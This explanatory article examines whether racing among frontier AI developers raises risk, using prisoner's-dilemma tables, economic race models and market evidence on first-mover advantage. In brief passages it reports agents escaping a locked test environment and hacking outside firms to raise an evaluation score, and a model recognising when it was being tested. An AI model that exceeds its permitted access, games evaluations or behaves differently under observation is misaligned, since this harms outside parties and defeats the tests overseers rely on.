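# Does competition between AI developers create risks that slower development would avoid?

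## The question and the argument behind it

The racing argument in AI policy holds that companies competing to be the first to build the most capable AI take risks that a slower pace would avoid. It concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability at the time. It describes their situation as a race dynamic, in which each developer speeds up because the others do, though all might prefer a slower pace. Researchers made the argument years before the companies did, but by 2026 the heads of several of those companies were making it themselves.

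If this argument is right, appeals to a single company's conscience will achieve little, and a common rule that limits every developer at once could achieve much more. If it is wrong, slowing down delays the benefits of AI for no gain. Those benefits may be large. Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic and wants a slower pace, still thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026).

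### How developers build and release a frontier system

Work on a frontier model starts with pretraining. Engineers run a very large amount of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and change the weights until the network predicts the data well. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the longest and most expensive stage, and says it gives a model its basic capabilities. Further training turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out computer tasks on its own.

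The developer then tests the model, often with outside evaluators, for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for signs that it departs from its instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the major companies all test before release but doubts that the tests have any real consequences. The results can also be hard to interpret. According to the non-profit 80,000 Hours (2026), testers of OpenAI's model Astra found that about half the time it could tell when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in a test may not show how it behaves elsewhere.

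Deployment means putting a trained system to use, either inside the company or by releasing it to customers. Internal use has become important because developers now use their models to help build the next ones. According to OpenAI's own figures, cited by 80,000 Hours, its agents do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all American companies, lead the field. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* placed the same four at the top in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the newest frontier model in early December, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq the next day and raised $81.3 billion. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with these four. Amodei, cited in Freedom Bunker's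 *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), says the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Developers can race to train the more capable system first or to reach customers first, and restraint in each race guards against different dangers. Holding back a release keeps a model away from customers who might misuse it, but thieves can still steal the model, and the company's own staff can still run it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts. No customer was involved. Rules for training and internal use cover accidents of this sort. Anthropic has adopted one such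 rule on trial: for 14 days after it finishes training a new model, its staff may not use that model for research into the capabilities of the next, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

Anthropic's spending gives a sense of how much money it takes to stay at the frontier. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that only 27 per cent of this served paying use. The other 73 per cent covered free users as well as training and research, so the share that went into the race to train was below 73 per cent.

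Companies compete for customers, investors and staff, while states compete for security and power. The two contests are linked because American developers and officials fear that a slowdown at home would give China the lead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* discusses them separately. It credits commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power, and treats what nations have at stake as a matter of security. The practical difference is who can enforce a rule, since companies in one country answer to one government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that regulation can sometimes check a race to the bottom, but that this is much harder beyond one state's borders.

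### Two developers and one table

Martin and Axios both call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, the game theory term for a case where each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been. In an invented example, developers A and B share a market worth 10. If both are careful or both are fast, each gets 5. If only one is fast, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each developer that goes fast also creates a risk of accidents, with an expected loss (the size of the damage times its probability) of 2 for itself and 2 for its rival. Each cell lists A's result first.

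| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A is fast** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by being careful and 6 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by being careful. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Even if both developers see that they would do better if both were careful, each still gains by going fast.

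Each developer goes fast because it bears only half of the accident losses that its speed causes. It gains 3 in the market and loses 2 in accidents. Its rival loses another 2, which is an externality, meaning a loss that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. If a court made each developer pay for the rival's loss as well, going fast would mean losing 4 to gain 3, and both would choose to be careful. A smaller prize would have the same effect. If speed gained a developer only 1 in the market, its own loss of 2 would be enough to deter it.

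Real developers may not face numbers in this order. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a similar matrix for actors pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and warns that only the ranking of the results matters. It then disputes the ranking, arguing that racing increases the danger to the racer, wins less than its advocates suppose, and provokes the opponent to race too.

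### The five premises

The argument as a whole runs as follows.

1. Arriving first pays.
2. Speed takes time and resources from safety.
3. Much of the harm from an accident falls on others.
4. No developer can slow down alone without losing ground.
5. Developers would use extra time to lower the risk.

Conclusion: competition produces risks that slower development would avoid.

The incentive to arrive first comes from first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from arriving before rivals. Askell and colleagues, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), trace this advantage to reputation, the capture of data, hardware and talent, and the cost to customers of switching supplier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and likens AI development to a winner-take-all contest. The market of December 2026 does not yet look like one, since four companies are within a few months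 of each other. A lead that rivals can erase within months is worth less than one that lasts, so the strength of the first premise depends on which kind of lead the leaders are getting.

Researchers often build the second premise into their models as an assumption. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that developers who act safely bear a cost that unsafe ones avoid, and that they also move more slowly. Anthropic provides a real example. In November 2026 it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and what people intend). UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from expanding capabilities to safety, compliance and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Those people cannot do both jobs at once. Some safety work conflicts less with speed because it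 makes a product more reliable and so easier to sell.

The Hugging Face break-in is also an example of harm to others, since the damage fell on firms that had no say in OpenAI's test. An accident would do some harm to the developer responsible too. One expert surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, because the public and regulators would turn on the whole industry. That gives each company some reason to be careful, but part of the backlash is an externality, because it would also fall on companies that had been careful.

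More testimony supports the fourth premise than any other. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. OpenAI's safety framework reflects this pressure. Since 2025, 80,000 Hours notes, it has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Automated research could make pausing set a company back further. 80,000 Hours estimates that a company pausing for a month today would lose about a month of its lead, but might lose several months against a rival whose AI does all the research.

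Yet developers do sometimes slow down alone. Anthropic did so in November, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The premise still holds if it means only that slowing down alone puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's delay has lasted six weeks so far. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and no company has offered to wait that long by itself.

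Good intentions may even add to the pressure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who spent almost two years at Anthropic, argues that people who believe their company is the most responsible one have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. This is one former employee's recollection, but the argument does not assume bad faith and could apply to any developer whose employees believe the same about it.

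The other four premises do not support the conclusion without the fifth, because delay by itself only moves the same accident to a later date. Amodei concedes that this was true of the pause proposed in 2023, which he thought made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn from them how to control strong ones. He now believes that current models are capable enough to study. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* summarizes his uses for the time as better operations, alignment research, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and improved testing. He proposes pacing, which means deliberately advancing AI capability more slowly, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

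### The survival claim

A second claim, often made alongside this argument, is that fast developers displace careful ones, whatever anyone intends. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, this doesn't depend on anyone choosing to be careless. Some developers happen to be faster, customers and investors go to them, and after some years the careful ones have a small share of the market or none. Biologists call this kind of process selection, in which variants that grow or copy faster become a larger share of the whole.

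Either claim can be true without the other. A developer may feel strong pressure to cut corners even in a market where doing so does not lead to growth, and companies that pay no attention to one another could still undergo selection. The survival claim depends on what the market rewards, and Amodei thinks it can reward care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top" in which recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then adopt the practice. If effects like this were strong enough, selection would favour careful developers. Amodei still regards the commercial race to the bottom as very real.

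### Which risks

Competition may affect the three kinds of risk in this debate differently. The most ordinary risk is faulty or untested products. These hurt the developer's own customers, who can complain, sue or leave, so the market corrects some faults. It doesn't correct faults that customers like. Another expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* saw competition as a major cause of one such fault, systems that tell users whatever keeps them in the conversation.

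Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to do harm. Martin cites a report by Anthropic on users who sought Claude's help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. The victims of such an attack would mostly be strangers to both the developer and the user, so the externality is large. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. A severe loss of control would be a shared hazard, a danger that one developer creates for all developers and the public. The developer's own survival would then be at stake, but it would still bear only a fraction of the total harm, and its own caution would give it little protection from a reckless rival.

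So the argument may hold for some risks but not others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) likewise argues that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change its effect, which has to be established for each setting.

### Where the idea comes from

The economic argument predates its application to AI. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled identical firms that each pay for a chance to complete an invention early, with the whole reward going to the first. More firms bring the invention sooner, although each spends less. Every firm still spends more than would be best for the firms jointly, because it ignores the losses it causes to rivals, so the harm in this model is wasted money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the risk of disaster, in a model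 where teams can get ahead by skimping on precautions, at the risk that the winner causes a catastrophe. Askell and colleagues (2019) combined the two approaches, comparing the AI race to a patent race and treating safety as a collective action problem. People in the industry later took up the argument. Employees issued their statement in July 2026, and Amodei called for a slower pace in September. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within twenty-four hours.

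## Economic models of the trade-off between speed and safety

The racing argument assumes that faster development leaves less time and fewer resources for safety, and that much of the harm from an accident falls on people other than the developer. Economists build these assumptions into a model and work out what self-interested developers would then do. Such a model can show which conditions the conclusion needs and what would weaken it, but not whether real companies behave that way. The four models below differ in what a developer decides. In the oldest, a team chooses how many precautions to take. In the other three, the choice is how to divide a budget, how fast to go, or when to release.

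### A race between teams of unequal skill

In a model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

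Suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount Δ. The leader would like to take full precautions, but each precaution lowers its score. If it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The second team would then win with a system that works with probability s − Δ, so overtaking is worth s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, the leader's system works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

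s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between teams, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, its safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the probability of disaster falls to 60 per cent. Disaster is most likely when the top two teams are equally capable, because the winner then has no lead and takes no precautions.

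An enmity of 1, which means that a firm considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, is an extreme assumption for companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies a similar model to firms, suggests two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's victory. Being first may bring only a modest advantage, and a disaster may damage the wider economy that the firm depends on. Both factors lower enmity and so raise the level of safety that the leading firm chooses.

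More knowledge makes this race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where s is the safety level and e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), capped at full safety.

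For two teams at enmity 1 with µ = 2, this gives full safety and no disaster. The paper's formulas give a disaster probability of 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. Public knowledge is dangerous because the leader cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close. With private knowledge, only teams that know they are weak take large risks, and weak teams seldom win. At low enmity, though, private knowledge can be more dangerous than public knowledge.

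The maximum µ also measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is larger, a team gains less by skimping on safety, and the risk falls regardless of what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

The model's main weakness for this question is that it leaves out time. Taking precautions lowers a team's place in the ranking, and no team can use extra months to learn how to make AI safer. In the model, a slower pace would help only if it also reduced enmity between teams, widened the leader's advantage or reduced the number of teams. The model also ends with the first success, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk, whereas today's developers release one system after another and those who are behind keep working.

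### One budget for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

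In the model, reaching AGI also has a positive expected value for the firms only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway.

An invented example shows how adding competitors can make AGI not worth building. The winner gains 40, but if there is a catastrophe, every firm loses 100, including any that stayed out. If two firms race and the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent, a firm certain to win would expect 0.85 × 40 − 0.15 × 100 = 19, so AGI would be worth building for that firm. If four firms race and the risk is 32 per cent, even a firm certain to win would expect 0.68 × 40 − 0.32 × 100 = −4.8, so all four would be better off if nobody built AGI.

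Suppose four firms are racing to develop AI. Winning is worth 40 to a firm, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, including any that has dropped out. One firm can't end the race by dropping out, because the other three carry on. If the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent without the firm and 32 per cent with it, dropping out is worth −30 to the firm. Staying in, with a one-in-four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, is worth 0.68 × (40 ÷ 4) − 0.32 × 100 = −25.2, so the firm stays in. Dziuda gives the same explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that a catastrophe would hit firms outside the race too, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

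*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning to an extreme case. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. This result holds only if a developer faces the same expected loss whether it or a rival deploys first. If a developer's own restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, the potential loss still deters it to some extent.

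In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can lower the risk because firms put some of them into safety, while above that number they raise it. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated market, and Dziuda suggests combining a cap on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a company may ask for industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since a common constraint relieves it of the pressure to keep pace. By this reasoning, executives who call for regulation while spending billions on the race may be sincere.

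The result about splitting up the industry assumes that total resources are fixed, but real competition draws in new money, as Anthropic's share sale in November illustrates. It therefore doesn't establish whether new entrants would still raise the risk if they brought their own funds, staff and safety teams.

### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the race in months and probabilities. His model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers.

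In Gan's model, the hazard is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. It rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A disaster at any lab destroys the value of every lab. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the hazard over the whole takeoff period. One more month of delay reduces it by an amount that Gan calls the value of a month, V. A lab accepts the extra month only if V reaches a threshold called the hurdle.

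If a common rule delays all the labs by a month, none loses its place in the race. They lose only by waiting longer for their rewards, and the monthly discount rate r measures that loss. The delay is therefore worthwhile for them if its safety benefit exceeds r.

A lab that delays alone faces a different calculation. If there are N labs, its own research causes only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes only V/N. It bears the whole cost of waiting, r, and its chance of winning the prize also falls. That second cost is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize as a share of the industry's final value and κ measures how strongly a month's head start affects who wins. The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle:

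V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan's example has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The first term is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 per cent a month, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent a month. Their sum is about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The assumed advantage of a head start is not extreme, since arriving a year early multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

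| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research (%) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Race in which each lab counts all the hazard from its own research | 2.75 | 3.1 | 33 |
| Race in which arriving early does not help to win the prize | 0.75 | 0.33 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6 |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months under the common rule. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47 per cent, so in this example getting most of the benefit requires a delay of several years.

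The two middle rows of the table show the risk when Gan removes one cause of the race at a time. The share of the risk reduction attributed to the contest for the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or 91 per cent. If Gan instead starts with the externality, by making each lab count all the hazard it creates, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent. Removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39 per cent.

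The share depends on which cause is removed first, because the two causes multiply each other. The better odds from arriving a month earlier are worth 2.5 per cent to a single lab. Because the lab counts only a third of the hazard, a month's delay must remove three times as much hazard to make up for those odds, so the 2.5 per cent becomes 7.5. Removing either the contest or this tripling slows the race sharply, and the effect they produce together is attributed to whichever is removed first. The average share over the two orders is 65 per cent.

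These numbers are scenario judgments, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and picks the value of κ that makes this their best choice. He attributes to the contest whatever part of that choice is not explained by impatience and the externality. The model therefore shows how large the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether real companies face one that large.

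If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7 per cent a month, and the contest explains 69 per cent of the gap if it is removed first or 20 per cent if it is removed second. If the risk is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ fits, because impatience and the externality alone would push the labs past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. He expects the risk of a full-speed takeoff to be higher than these general estimates, but someone who accepts them for this case would have little need of the contest to explain the labs' speed.

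The model also leaves customer revenue out of a lab's decision, even though a racing lab devotes 45 per cent of its computing power to customers. Revenue could slow a company's development by giving it a reason to spend computing power on serving customers today, or speed it up by giving it a reason to offer them a better model sooner. The common rule maximizes only the labs' joint payoff and leaves out consumers' gains and the public's losses, so 69 months is not an estimate of what would be best for society.

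In Gan's model, labs respond to safer technology by going faster. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the risk falls from 75 to 63 per cent when the labs keep to their old speed. But they then raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, which brings the risk back up to 66 per cent. The race therefore cancels about a quarter of the initial reduction in risk.

If labs published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard from its own research, because that research would advance all of them. In theory, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Equal capability is the worst case in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams can still break a tie by skimping on precautions, which labs in Gan's model cannot do. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign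 rivals read what they publish.

### Releasing now or waiting

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model the decision to deploy. Two firms each have a finished system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system in the first period, or test it and release it in the second. A safe system earns a firm 1 per period if it has the market to itself and half of that if the two firms share the market equally. An unsafe system causes an accident, and the firm pays liability L and then withdraws the system. If only one firm releases early and its system is safe, that firm keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when the other enters.

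Suppose that a system is unsafe with probability 0.55, that liability is 1, and that testing catches every fault. A firm that releases early and alone expects a first-period profit of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. Suppose also that k is 0.8 and that both systems rest on the same technology, so either both are safe or both are unsafe. If the two periods count equally, the model's formulas give these expected profits, with A's listed first.

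| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.225, 0.225 | 0.09, 0.26 |
| **A releases early** | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.175, 0.175 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms release early and get 0.175 each when they could each have had 0.225. Choi and colleagues call it a race to the bottom. With perfect testing, it happens when the gain from entering the market first exceeds the expected first-period loss. Here the gain is 0.135, which is the probability that both systems are safe (0.45) times the extra market share (0.3), and the loss is 0.10.

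Similar technology makes a premature release more likely. If the two systems had independent faults, the probability that both were safe would be 0.45 × 0.45, and the gain from releasing first would drop to 0.06. Neither firm would then want to release early alone, because its first-period loss of 0.10 would exceed that gain. But if one did, the other would follow, because sharing the market would also split the loss, leaving each firm with 0.05. The firms would therefore either both wait or both release early, and they would release early because of what Choi and colleagues call the fear of missing out.

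Competition can also make firms wait too long. Suppose testing catches only 80 per cent of unsafe systems, while a release reveals to everyone whether the system is safe. If both firms use the same technology, each can learn from the other's release whether its own system is safe. When the chance of a fault is 0.59 and k is 0.6, each firm expects a payoff of 0.115 if both release early and 0.099 if both wait. If only one releases early, it expects 0.066 and its rival expects 0.164. Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and end up worse off than if both had released early. For a given first-mover advantage, competition therefore tends to cause premature release at moderate risk and excessive waiting at higher risk. At very high risk it makes no difference, because the firms would hold back anyway.

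The firms in this example wait too long only if the goal is to maximize their joint profit. An accident may do far more harm to the public than the firm has to pay for. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, and later benefits don't weigh much more heavily than earlier ones, society does best if both firms hold back. In that case, each firm's wish to let the other go first would protect the public.

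This model also gives the fullest treatment of harm to others. For a single firm without competitors, Choi and colleagues calculate that the liability that would lead it to choose the best timing for society equals the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is the benefit to consumers for each unit of profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should pay for half the harm. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would pay for all of the harm but receive only half of the benefit. With two firms, the right liability still doesn't prevent a race to the bottom, because each firm can take market share from the other.

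The model describes the risks from faulty products better than those from loss of control. It assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and that the damage then stops, which may not hold for a system that has been stolen or that resists shutdown. It also begins with a finished product, so it doesn't cover accidents during training or testing, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

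### The number of developers

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually raises the danger. At enmity 1, with capability ranging from 0 to 1 and public knowledge, the probability of disaster is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. The exception is when knowledge is private and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

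In Gan's example, the risk of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing labs, from 53 per cent with two to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Each additional lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from, and reduces the share of the industry's total risk that each lab treats as its own.

Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion to the one he and his co-authors reached a year later, that splitting up the industry raises the risk. In the 2025 model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger against rivals, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone, so the overall risk depends on the least restricted system. A single developer would choose a safer level than competitors do, and the risk is highest with two competitors.

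In one of Polborn's examples, the value of winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and small differences in strength strongly affect who wins. His formula gives a catastrophe probability of 42 per cent with two developers, 32 per cent with five and 21 per cent with ten. The probability falls because slightly loosening restrictions is less likely to be enough to beat all rivals when there are more of them, while the developer's own loss in a catastrophe stays the same. These figures are for the safest equilibrium, but there is always another in which every developer drops all restrictions.

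The models' results differ largely because of how each treats the risk added by a new developer. In Polborn's model, ten developers together carry the same risk as one at the same level of restriction. That assumption would fit a flaw in a method they all share. If each developer can have its own accident, every new one adds another source of risk. Gan also tests this case and finds that each lab may do less research as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises.

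The choice of assumption matters for merger policy. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. If four leading developers merged into two, the risk would fall from 81 to 53 per cent in Gan's example but rise from 35 to 42 per cent in Polborn's. Gan's assumption seems closer to the facts for accidents inside individual companies, but neither model supports a general rule that fewer competitors are safer.

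### What produces the results

In all four models, part of what a developer gains by going faster comes at its rivals' expense, and that part disappears when every developer speeds up. The same mechanism is behind the prisoner's dilemma.

The models differ in the assumption that produces the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can give up safety to gain rank, so a team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume limited resources and a very large reward for being first. Gan's long delay depends on safety knowledge accumulating over time. Otherwise, neither his racing labs nor labs under his common rule would slow down. In Choi and colleagues' model, developers rush because the first mover gets a larger market share, and wait because a rival's release gives them information.

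These models do not test whether safety work slows real developers down, because they assume some form of that trade-off. They support the claim about harm to others more strongly, since they show how a developer that would itself suffer in a catastrophe can still accept too much risk. Gan, like Armstrong and colleagues, counts only the developers' own losses, so both probably understate the gap between what competitors choose and what the public would want.

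The results also depend heavily on the reward for being first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take full precautions if they don't mind a rival winning (enmity 0). In Choi and colleagues' model, firms wait if there is no first-mover advantage and testing is perfect. In Gan's example, halving the effect of a head start cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, and doubling it makes the labs move at the highest speed the model allows.

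## What the market pays for being first and for being safe

The race models depend heavily on the reward for being first, so the racing argument needs evidence that AI companies get one. A developer with the best AI system in a given month will sell more that month, but it has a first-mover advantage only if it keeps customers, data or money once other companies offer something as good.

OpenAI is the obvious test case because ChatGPT came out before its rivals' chatbots. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.8 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion. OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figure comes from a press report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. Investors have misjudged OpenAI's sales before. They put its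 annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a whole year) at $70 billion in September, when it was about $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. But Anthropic would be ahead for the quarter even if OpenAI's true figure were 50% higher.

The change came earlier among business customers. OpenAI's share of use fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic reached 32 per cent, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). OpenAI still had more than 900 million consumers a week in early 2026, which some investors regard as lasting protection. Arriving first won OpenAI many users but did not stop a later company from overtaking it in sales.

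### Where a lasting advantage could come from

Network effects are the classic source of first-mover advantage. A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as others join, as a social network does. One person's use of Claude does little directly for other users, but more users could supply more data, which could improve the model and attract still more users. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued that this loop, together with high training costs, could make AI a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two.

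Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that user data have mattered less since late 2024. Developers now improve their models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model works on problems in an artificial environment that checks its answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Engineers build these environments, so a developer can make progress without many users. Watching customers may still help engineers decide which environments to build, but this feedback loop is weaker than the one Narechania described.

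Customers also seem able to switch suppliers easily. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warned investors that many of its large clients had no long-term contract, and nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's hype vs Anthropic's strategy* that even Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner, announced in September 2025 that it would offer Claude in its Copilot office software. Switching could become harder if companies build more of their work around one supplier's agents.

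Skilled staff give a developer an advantage, but they can leave. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, and researchers who change employers take with them what they learned about what worked and what failed.

Capital is the hardest of these advantages to match. PYMNTS puts Anthropic's commitments to infrastructure at $518 billion or more, and Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's earliest investors, claims that OpenAI's spending on computing gives it a fundamental cost advantage. Goldstein and Salib play down the advantage of capital by comparing sales with training costs, which are only part of what developers spend. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train and GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

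Such sums keep most newcomers away from the frontier, but they don't protect the company that got there first from equally rich rivals. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* described Anthropic as the leader but warned that its lead "could be fleeting" because Google was about to raise $80 billion for its own build-out.

Staying slightly behind the frontier is much cheaper than leading. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a $1 billion model for $250 million sixteen months later. A model's abilities also rise slowly with the computing power used to train it, so a developer that spends a tenth as much gets a model that is only somewhat worse. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which was far better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure excludes the research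 that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published figure leaves out research too, and that others can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

### How long leads last

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. From early 2024 the leading model changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. This median is per model, so it may understate how long a company stays ahead, since a company can replace its own leading model and keep the lead.

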